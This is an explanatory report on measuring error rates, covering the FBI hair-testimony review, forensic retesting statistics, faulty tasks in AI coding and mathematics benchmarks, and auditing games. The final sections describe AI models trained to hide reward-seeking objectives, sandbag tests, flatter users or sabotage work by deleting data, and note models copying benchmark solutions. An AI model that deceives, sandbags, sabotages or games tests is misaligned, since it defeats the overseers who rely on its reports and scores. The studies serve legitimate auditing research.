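The FBI reviewed its examiners' testimony on microscopic hair comparison by reading trial transcripts, so it did not have to wait for errors to surface. The examiners had compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs. IFLScience reports that the review covered trials from 1980 to 1999 and began after the exoneration of three men whom three different FBI hair examiners had helped to convict.

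The reviewers judged each transcript against a written list of three kinds of error. Wisconsin Watch (2017) describes two of them: stating or implying that a hair could only have come from one person, and attaching a statistical weight to the match. Neither claim has scientific support, since different people's hairs can look alike even under a powerful microscope.

By April 2015, the FBI had reviewed more than 500 of the nearly 3,000 cases within the review's scope, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair Analysis Cases*. In 268 of the reviewed cases, an examiner had testified against the defendant at trial, and 257 of the transcripts (96%) contained erroneous statements. At least 35 defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. When a defendant had pleaded guilty, there was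 no testimony, so the reviewers could check only the laboratory report. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a joint press release with the FBI and others, adds that 26 of 28 examiners had made such errors in testimony or reports.

The 96% measures how often the transcripts contained errors in testimony, not how often the matches were wrong. An examiner who swears that a hair could have come only from the defendant has made an error even if the hair was his. If an examiner says only that a hair is similar to the defendant's, the transcript passes, even when the hair came from a stranger.

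But the review is a much better measure of faulty statements than a log, because reviewers could still read the statements decades later even if nobody had noticed the faults at the time. A share of 96% also leaves little doubt that the problem was how the FBI's examiners generally testified, not a few careless individuals.

### Why reviews after a scandal overstate the general rate

The cases in the hair review represented hair testimony reasonably well. The exonerations led the FBI to examine one technique over one period, and the review then included cases that nobody had complained about. The 268 trials were not a random sample, and they excluded testimony that had helped defendants, but selection can hardly explain a rate as high as 96%. It would be a mistake to apply that rate to the FBI's other forensic work, which the exonerations had given no reason to examine.

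Many reviews examine cases chosen because someone suspected an error. Suppose a laboratory has issued 10,000 reports and 100 are wrong. A review of 200 reports that lawyers or detectives have questioned finds that 40 are wrong. The error rate is 20% among the reviewed reports but 1% across all the laboratory's reports. Queensland's retesting has a similar limit because it covers samples affected by a policy already known to be faulty.

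Including the case that caused the scandal makes the bias worse. The Rhode Island consultant re-examined 14 cases besides the Pawtucket murder and found no other false identifications. Counting all 15 would give an error rate of 6.7%, but the Pawtucket case is in the count only because its identification was wrong.

Not every review that follows bad publicity has this bias. De Knijff and Lindemans began theirs after the newspaper story, but they analysed the laboratory's own log, which tends to undercount errors, so their review does too.

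### Retesting a random sample

A laboratory can avoid both problems by choosing issued reports at random and having someone repeat the work. The South Korean programme described earlier does this with microbes from patients. If a forensic laboratory repeated the work for 300 such reports and found that 6 were wrong, for example, its estimated error rate would be 6 / 300, or 2%.

The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 0.7%, a sample of 300 would have about a 2.5% chance of containing six or more wrong reports, and if it were 4.3%, the chance of six or fewer would also be about 2.5%. If the laboratory issues 20,000 reports a year, probably between 140 and 860 of them are wrong. Narrowing the interval to between 1.5% and 2.5% would take about 3,000 retests.

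Unlike a trial, retesting can also estimate the false-discovery rate directly, because a random sample of casework contains true positives in roughly their real proportion. If 120 of the 300 reports were positive and 2 of those were wrong, the false-discovery rate would be 1.7%. The interval is wide, from 0.2% to 5.9%, so a laboratory most concerned about false matches should retest more of its positive reports.

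### Correcting for an imperfect review

So far the example assumes that the second test is always right. In practice a reviewer will miss some errors and challenge some correct results. Let *Se* be the chance that she flags a real error, and *Sp* the chance that she passes a correct result. If the true error rate is *r*, the share of reports she flags is

*p* = *r* × *Se* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *Sp*)

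The first term is the errors she catches and the second is her false alarms. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With *p* at 2%, *Se* at 60% and *Sp* at 99%, the corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.59, or about 1.7%. This is close to the original 2% only because the errors the reviewer missed nearly offset her false alarms. The 300 reports would contain about five real errors, of which she found three and missed two. Her other three flags were false alarms.

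The answer depends heavily on *Sp*. The next table keeps *p* at 2% and *Se* at 60%.

| *Sp* | Expected false alarms among the 6 flags | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 3.3% |
| 99.5% | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 2.9 | 1.7% |
| 98.5% | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| 98% | 6 | 0% |

Lowering *Sp* from 100% to 98% takes the estimate from 3.3% to zero. Below 98% the formula gives a negative rate, which would mean the reviewer raised fewer flags than false alarms alone should have produced. *Se* matters less here. With *Sp* at 99%, raising *Se* from 40% to 90% lowers the estimate from 2.6% to 1.1%. False alarms have so much influence because nearly all the reports are correct, so even a small chance of wrongly challenging each one can produce a large share of the flags.

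The interval also widens. Applying the formula to its two ends, with *Se* at 60% and *Sp* at 99%, gives a range from zero to 5.6%. The review therefore can't rule out that the laboratory made no errors, even when *Se* and *Sp* are treated as known exactly.

Kloosterman cites a 2013 study of genetic tests in which false positives would have had serious consequences. A second laboratory repeated 1,001 tests and disagreed with the original result in 10. Two of these were false positives by the original laboratories, whose overall accuracy was 99.8%. Counting every disagreement as an error would have raised their error rate from 0.2% to 1.0%. If the other eight were the second laboratory's mistakes, its *Sp* was about 99.2%.

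A laboratory could estimate *Sp* by mixing reports known to be correct into the review. But showing with 95% confidence that *Sp* is at least 99% would take 299 such reports with no false alarms, about as many as the reports under review. It usually takes less work to have a third analyst settle each disagreement without knowing which result was the original. If she is reliable, she will reject the three false alarms in the example and confirm the three real errors. The laboratory then has to correct only for the errors the reviewer missed. Three in 300 is 1%, and dividing by 60% gives 1.7% again, but the interval, about 0.3% to 4.8%, no longer includes zero.

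*Se* depends on where the review begins. Of the NFI's 21 known wrong conclusions, 13 arose in interpretation or reporting, so a reviewer might have found them by rereading the original data. Six arose in the analysis and might have been found only by repeating the laboratory work. The other two arose when someone collected, labelled or stored the sample, and a second analyst who starts with a mislabelled tube will confirm the wrong answer. Like a verifier, the reviewer should not know the original conclusion.

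### Which casework can be retested

A second test is most useful when the material survives and an instrument can measure the property in dispute.

| Type of work | What a retest can check | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Seized drugs | What the stored material contains | Whether it is the material police seized |
| Blood alcohol | The concentration in a sealed spare tube | Whether alcohol escaped or formed in storage |
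| Breath alcohol | Usually nothing, because no breath remains | Whether the original reading was right |
| DNA | The profile from leftover material | Whether contamination happened before sampling |
| Microscopic hair comparison | Whether DNA from a surviving hair contradicts the match | Which person it came from, if the DNA is too degraded |
| Bullets and fingerprints | Whether another examiner agrees | Whether either examiner is right |

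Items in AI benchmarks are easier to re-examine than most physical evidence because the question and answer key don't deteriorate. Bullets also survive, but re-examining them gives only a second opinion, and examiners in the FBI/Ames study often disagreed with each other. Occasionally other evidence shows whether an examiner was right, as when the cartridge cases from the Pawtucket murder matched a second gun. Such cases are too rare and unusual to show how often examiners make false identifications, so estimating that rate still requires evidence prepared for testing.

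Even in DNA work, the cases that a laboratory can retest may differ from the rest. Analysts are more likely to use up a tiny sample than a large one, and tiny samples are harder to interpret. If the laboratory retests only what it has left, it will probably underestimate its error rate. It should instead draw the random sample from all its reports and count the ones it cannot retest. Suppose 60 of the 300 sampled reports have no material left, and the laboratory finds 6 errors in the other 240. The error rate among those 240 is 2.5%, but the rate for all 300 could be anything from 2%, if the 60 reports that could not be retested were all right, to 22%, if they were all wrong.

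## Faulty items in AI coding and mathematics benchmarks

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with stored answers or grading programs, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it passes. If a stored answer is wrong, a model can answer correctly and still fail, like a laboratory that disagrees with a mistaken consensus. In 2026 OpenAI found many faulty tasks when it re-examined two popular coding benchmarks, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, found many when it corrected a mathematics benchmark that it runs.

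### How a coding benchmark scores an answer

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model receives the text of a request and the code as it stood before human developers resolved the request, then writes a patch, or change to the code. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works. The model passes the task only if every test passes.

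The tests usually come from the developers' own fix, and their verdict serves as the assigned value. The ground truth is whether the patch really does what the task asks. The two can differ in either direction:

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a detail the task never mentions | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the model would have to guess | Rejects correct patches |
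| The tests cover more than the task | The task describes one fault in a number-theory function, but the tests check fixes for three | Rejects correct patches |
| The tests check too little | A new cache passes even if it never stores or returns anything | Accepts wrong patches |
| The tests expect a wrong answer | "Is not one of" must return false for a value that is not on the list | Rejects correct patches, accepts wrong ones |

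The first two examples are from OpenAI. The cache example is from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), and the reversed operator is from a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up, 500-problem version of SWE-bench. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

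OpenAI selected the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they flagged. OpenAI reports material faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 26 they checked for functions that the task did not describe. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

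OpenAI does not report how often the engineers agreed. If each of the six reviewers independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a sound problem, at least one would object 26% of the time. The additional team should have rejected many of these mistaken objections, but it was re-checking faults that reviewers had already reported. That may have made it more likely to agree, since firearms examiners disagree less often when they know the first examiner's answer.

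The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had trouble with them. Tests that reject correct patches are one cause of such trouble, so the audit has the same bias as a review of only those laboratory reports that somebody has questioned. If the reviewers were right about all 82 problems they judged faulty, the rate for the whole benchmark is at least 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The audit gives no useful upper limit, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 problems. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, also object to applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark and say that a rate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample.

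*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an extreme case of this selection. Experts audited 152 cases from three benchmarks and blamed the benchmark or its grader for 148 of them. This doesn't mean that 97% of the benchmarks' questions were faulty, because as models improve, they answer most of the sound questions correctly and the faulty ones make up a growing share of their remaining errors.

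Aggarwal and Hu (2026) at Purdue University have since checked all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, they gave each task and its tests to two language models from different companies, and flagged the problem if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct patch. They flagged 117 problems, or 23%. The flagged share was 85% among problems that none of the 30 best submissions had solved, but 5% among those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. A sample of failures will therefore contain a much higher proportion of faulty problems than the benchmark as a whole.

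Aggarwal and Hu also measured their judges' accuracy on tasks already known to be faulty or sound. The pair of judges caught 89% of the faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. With these figures, the earlier formula for an imperfect review gives 22.5%, which barely changes the estimate. But these tasks were clear cases. If the judges wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary sound tasks, the corrected estimate would be about 17%, close to the minimum from OpenAI's audit.

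*SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review of 200 tasks drawn at random from the 1,534 in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The reviewers found 68 faulty tasks, a rate of 34%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 41%. Because the sample was random, this rate estimates the rate for the whole development set without a separate argument about how the tasks were selected.

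### SWE-bench Pro: 30% of tasks broken and a score of 80.3%

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The next day, a writer on LessWrong called SWE-bench Pro much worse than SWE-bench Verified. The writer had audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude, an AI model, and complained that many tests barely checked the required function.

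OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI used an automated filter to check the instructions, tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731 tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions before they saw the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's figure of "about 30%" lies between the two results.

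The engineers and the agents agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases, and "not broken" was never the engineers' most common answer for a task. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter had already flagged every task they saw. OpenAI does not mention giving them any tasks known to be sound, which would have shown how often they raised false alarms. The two reviews also left out the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The 30% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

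Other audits of the same 731 tasks have put the faulty share at between about a third and two-thirds. Aggarwal and Hu ran their two judges on the tasks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to rate the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100, and only 461 tasks reached the threshold of 80. Dan and colleagues, who include staff at Scale AI, repaired or removed 480 tasks.

| Audit | What it counted | Share of the 731 tasks |
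|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that reject some reasonable patch | 35.3% |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Tests rated below 80 | 36.9% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | 65.7% |

The last figure is so high mainly because it includes 247 tasks with defects in the grading software or its environment, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. Some of these defects could make a correct patch fail, but many of the repairs were precautionary. Excluding these tasks and a miscellaneous group leaves 212 tasks, or 29%. The estimates are closer together than they look, though they don't all measure the same thing.

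A broken task can still be solvable. When OpenAI published its audit, the best reported score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, but no model could have scored above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible.

A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers are right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken tasks. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the total. Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of its passes came from tasks with a different main fault, usually one that tends to reject correct patches.

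A model can pass such a task by guessing the detail that the tests require, perhaps from the style of the surrounding code. The original fix may also have been in its training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the task did not ask for, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

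Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark, more than the gap between 70% and 80.3%. It is unclear whether the model that scored 80.3% also copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions from project histories.

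With a score of 80.3%, that model could therefore have passed anywhere from 70% to 100% of the sound tasks, even if the engineers were right about every task. The lower figure assumes it passed all 249 broken tasks, which leaves 338 passes among the 482 sound ones. The upper figure assumes it passed only 105 broken tasks.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath contains unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. A model being tested submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

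In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that after that review, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The update addressed errors in 42% of all problems, including 38% of the 50 hardest and 43% of the rest.

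Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, this figure is a share of the whole benchmark. It includes only the errors that reviewers found, and others may remain.

Errors in a mathematics benchmark are more likely to lower scores than to raise them. If the stored answer is wrong, every correct answer fails, and a wrong one passes only if the model makes the same mistake. This is consistent with Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), which reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections while the rankings stayed broadly the same.

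### Why earlier checks missed the faults

People had checked all three benchmarks before release. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. For SWE-bench Pro, people wrote a fuller description of every task, listing the requirements and the names that the tests would use. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems.

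Some faults are missed because they are hard to see until someone tries a different solution. Dan and colleagues looked for faults in SWE-bench Pro in two ways. First, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and a human reviewed the agent's findings. Separately, strong models attempted every task, and another model examined their failures. The attempts exposed 39 tasks that appeared faulty but that the comparison had missed. In one, two systems named a Mac application "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the tests expected "Sample".

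Such attempts were less informative when the benchmarks were new. The leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so most of the early failures were probably the models' mistakes, and reviewers had few correct but unusual patches to examine.

Seeing the original fix might plausibly also lead reviewers to regard its arbitrary choices as natural, but Aggarwal and Hu found no sign of this when they tested their AI judges. The judges caught 87% of the faulty tasks in a development set when shown the original fix and 81% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Human reviewers may behave differently.

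Checking a mathematics problem properly can mean solving it again, which may take an expert days. A reviewer who only reads the author's solution can make the same mistake as the author.

A second review can also leave faulty tasks uncorrected. BIRD's makers changed some tasks after their own manual review in 2025, but 47 of the 68 faulty tasks in the random sample described above were still unchanged.

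Dan and colleagues used a better check for the instructions they repaired. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a patch from the new instructions alone, and they added the repair to the benchmark only if that patch passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that a person can solve the task as written, but not that every correct patch will pass. If the tests still rejected 30% of correct patches, one engineer's correct patch would have a 70% chance of passing and leaving the fault undetected.

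### From faulty tasks to a wrong score

A faulty task changes a model's score only if it changes the verdict on that model's answer. Overly strict tests make no difference when the patch is wrong anyway, and weak tests make none when it is right. Let *t* be the share of tasks that a model really solves. If FNR is the share of its correct patches that the tests reject, and FPR the share of its wrong patches that they accept, its score is

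*t* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *t*) × FPR

Suppose, for illustration, that the tests reject 15% of correct patches and accept 20% of wrong ones.

| Tasks really solved | Score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 33% |
| 57% | 57% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 95% | 82% |

The same faults make the weakest model look better than it is and the strongest look worse. They also shrink the differences between models by about a third, so a 15-point improvement, from 80% to 95%, shows up as only 10 points.

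Aggarwal and Hu estimated how strict tests affect real scores. They had a language model loosen test requirements that the flagged tasks never stated, then reran 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, and 61% passed. Loosening tests will let some wrong patches through, so for comparison they also loosened the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, where 29% of the failed patches passed. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. Faults in 23% of the tasks therefore lowered any one score by at most 12 points.

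Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed, so a patch can break something else and still pass. When they ran all the available developer tests on 877 patches that had passed, 68 (7.8%) failed. Another team strengthened the tests in a project called SWE-ABS and rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best submissions. At that rate, a submission that had scored 75% would drop to about 60%.

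Some of those rejections may themselves be mistakes. Wu and colleagues note that the SWE-ABS team found new tests tied to the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove those tests. It's quite possible that many verdicts on individual SWE-bench Verified tasks are wrong but the errors cancel out, leaving the total score roughly right.

Researchers sometimes correct for only one type of error. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had software maintainers review patches that had passed the tests, and assumed the maintainers would reject every patch that had failed. METR called this assumption fairly reasonable, but Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that it would understate how many patches the maintainers would accept.

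### Rankings and safety decisions

Faults that affect all models equally do not change their ranking, and this seems to be largely what happened with FrontierMath. The ranking can change when the tests misjudge some models more often than others. For example, one model might really solve 80% of tasks and another 78%, both with the error rates in the example above. If the weaker model remembers some of the original fixes and the tests reject only 8% of its correct patches, it will score 76% and the better model 72%.

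On SWE-bench Verified, 28 of the 30 best submissions would change rank, by up to ten places, if all the patches that newly pass under looser tests counted. All 30 changed rank under the stronger tests from SWE-ABS. But the top submissions have similar scores, so small corrections can reorder them. Counting all the newly passing patches would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each submission's score, so it could not reverse the order of two submissions more than 27 tasks (5.4 percentage points) apart.

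Safety decisions depend more on a model's level of ability than on its ranking. OpenAI says that benchmark results inform its release and safety decisions, but does not say whether the faults changed any of them. The Center for AI Safety had also adopted SWE-bench Pro, partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Nobody can work out the chance of a wrong decision from the share of faulty tasks, because that chance depends on how close a score is to the level that would trigger action and on what other evidence the developer has.

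Suppose a developer planned to add safeguards once a model could solve 85% of a benchmark. With the invented error rates above, a model that really solved 85% of the tasks would score only 75%, and a model would have to solve every task to score 85%. A developer who relied on the score alone would add the safeguards too late. Weak tests could instead lead a developer to add safeguards too early or trust a coding agent with work it cannot do.

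People could easily have mistaken the slowdown in SWE-bench Verified scores for a slowdown in progress. If the 82 faulty problems had been impossible to solve, no model could have scored above 83.6%, and the best had already reached 80.9%. Scores would have levelled off however quickly the models were improving.

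## Trials in which AI auditors search for a planted flaw

Researchers can test auditors of AI models by planting a fault, so that they know what the auditors should find. People who audit a benchmark for faulty tasks have no such answer key. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as favouring one country's interests, and gives it to auditors who do not know what the behaviour is. The auditors may be people or AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through many steps. Unlike quality-system auditors, who examine an organisation's procedures, they examine how a model behaves.

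### How the design compares with a proficiency trial

In an auditing game the model is the test sample, and the auditor is in the position of the laboratory.

| | Proficiency trial | Auditing game |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Known from how the organiser made the sample | Known for the planted behaviour, but not for the model's other faults |
| Blindness | Participants usually know it is a test | Auditors know it is a test, but not what the flaw is |
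| Difficulty | The organiser can imitate routine samples | The organiser has few known natural flaws to imitate |
| Number of trials | A few rounds a year | A handful with human teams, thousands with AI agents |

The first row matters because a model may have faults besides the planted one. A chemist who adds ethanol to alcohol-free blood knows how much alcohol is in the tube. A team that trains a model to flatter its users can check that it now flatters them more, but does not know what other faults it already had. An auditor who reports one of those faults gets no credit, even though the fault is real.

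Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can play it any number of times, starting each time with no memory of earlier attempts.

### The hidden-objectives study

Later studies build on a game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) and reported in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Anthropic researchers trained a version of the company's model Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. They invented 52 biases for these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and the trained model tailored its answers to them. It did not disclose this when asked.

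Four teams investigated the model for a few days. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

VentureBeat reports that when researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, the text sometimes revealed the objective. It reports that they also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, and found features linked to the objective that were active even during innocuous conversations.

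Three successes in four is a rate of 75%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 19.4% to 99.4%. That interval assumes the four teams were comparable, and one had much less access. The three teams with full access all succeeded, so the earlier formula for a clean record gives an upper bound of 63% on their chance of missing the objective. The study is also weak evidence that limited access caused the fourth team to fail. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team.

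All four teams examined the same model, so the study measures how easy one flaw was to find. Adding more teams would not have changed that, just as asking more examiners about one pair of fingerprints reveals little about other pairs.

Samuel Marks, a lead author on the study, told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors look for a hidden goal and fail to find one, "that will provide some assurance". The amount of assurance depends on where the auditors' true success rate lies in the interval. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and its auditors never raise false alarms. If they find such goals 75% of the time, a clean audit lowers the chance to 2.7%. With a success rate at the bottom of the interval, the chance would fall only to 8.2%, and with one at the top, it would fall to 0.07%.

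### Automated auditors on the same game

In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for three AI agents. The first won the hidden-objectives game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If four independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. If the researchers ran many more than four copies, either the runs repeated the same mistakes or correct answers got lost when the findings were combined.

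The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the 42% may be too favourable despite their precautions against overfitting. But repeated runs let them compare tools, which was not possible with only four human teams. They found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. This supports the idea that the fourth human team failed because it lacked access.

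The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named, so it does not have to discover the flaw itself. Its tests distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that did not in 88% of runs, which is a good result for measuring a known flaw.

The third agent holds hundreds of probing conversations and looks for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours (95% interval 35% to 93%), and a person had to review the many conversations it flagged. One reader of the post complained that the agent missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberately poor research and code written only to pass its tests.

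### Success rates across 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested automated auditing on a much larger set of models in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two models were trained on example conversations and two on documents describing it. In each pair, one model was less likely than the other to admit the behaviour.

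An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
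| Fixing the first words of a reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The training method used to plant a behaviour had a large effect on the agent's success rate. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models that were less reluctant to confess, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models that were more reluctant. The best tool reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

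A tool can make an auditor worse by distracting it. Agents with Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with reports used their questions to check Petri's suggestions. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. In other cases, agents misread good evidence. Petri's reports plainly described how one model grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

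A tool that lowered the average could still help with particular behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent recognised in 60 of 64 runs a model that withheld information from users who might harm animals, but recognised in only 17 a model that deferred to mistaken users. With Petri's reports, it recognised them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. An auditor would probably do best to use several tools in separate runs, so that one tool's false leads do not affect the others.

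Each percentage comes from 896 runs, but these cover only 14 behaviours, so they are less informative than 896 independent runs would be. If the runs were independent, the interval for ordinary chat would be 32% to 39%. If the agent either always or never found a given behaviour, 35.5% would be equivalent to finding about 5 behaviours out of 14, and the interval would be 13% to 65%. The right interval lies between these two. The narrower one describes how the agent would do if tested again on the same 56 models, and the wider one is closer to what a developer needs to know about a new flaw.

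Allowing ten guesses makes the test more lenient. Someone who had seen the list of 14 behaviours could, without investigating anything, name the same ten every time and be right for 40 of the 56 models, or 71%. The agent had not been given the list, but some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are obvious guesses. Running the agent on the original, untrained model would show how often its guesses match the list by chance. Later auditors may also have an unfair advantage, because Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models and training data.

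### What happened when some of the models had no planted flaw

All four teams in the hidden-objectives study audited a flawed model, and so did every run in the AuditBench table. An auditor that reported a serious flaw in every model would therefore never have raised a false alarm in either study. To measure false alarms, an organiser has to include control models with no planted flaw and hide from the auditors which ones they are.

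Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did this with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. The auditors received five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. The other three did not, though two of them had harmless oddities, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer. The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase. In the second they had another 80 and could also train the models further. They gave these probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

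| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The organisers judged that the auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, the auditors suspected all three benign models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". A common way to score probabilities is the average squared difference from the truth, counting sandbagging as 1 and benign as 0, so lower is better. The auditors scored 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second. Answering 50% for every model would have scored 0.25.

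Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities. The rules may have encouraged this, because winning required a probability of at least 90% for every sandbagging model. But the table shows that the auditors could not tell the sandbagging models from the others. An audit with only sandbagging models would not have shown how the auditors rated models without the flaw, and the first phase would have looked like a success rate of 50%.

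Further training was the most useful method. Training on a single worked example of a test question brought both sandbagging models up to their full ability on that test. But training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Yew, or on the one test where Oak underperformed. Later analysis suggests that they would probably have classified both models correctly, although by then everyone knew the correct classifications. A forum post about the study, *Auditing games for sandbagging*, adds that the sandbagging models were probably too similar to benign models that had not been brought up to their full ability.

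The result was much better when the flawed models did not hide their behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. Three of the five models sabotaged the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two were controls. Petri generated about 2,100 conversations. One researcher, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then classified all five models correctly in two hours.

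Someone guessing by coin toss would get all five right once in 32 attempts, so the score is unlikely to be luck. However, the upper bounds on the error rates are very loose, at 63% for missed saboteurs and 78% for false alarms.

The automated report identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but averages over thousands of conversations, many with milder faults, hid them. The researcher found these examples by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Testing only the automated part would have given a 33% success rate, and testing only the full audit would not have shown how much it depended on the researcher.

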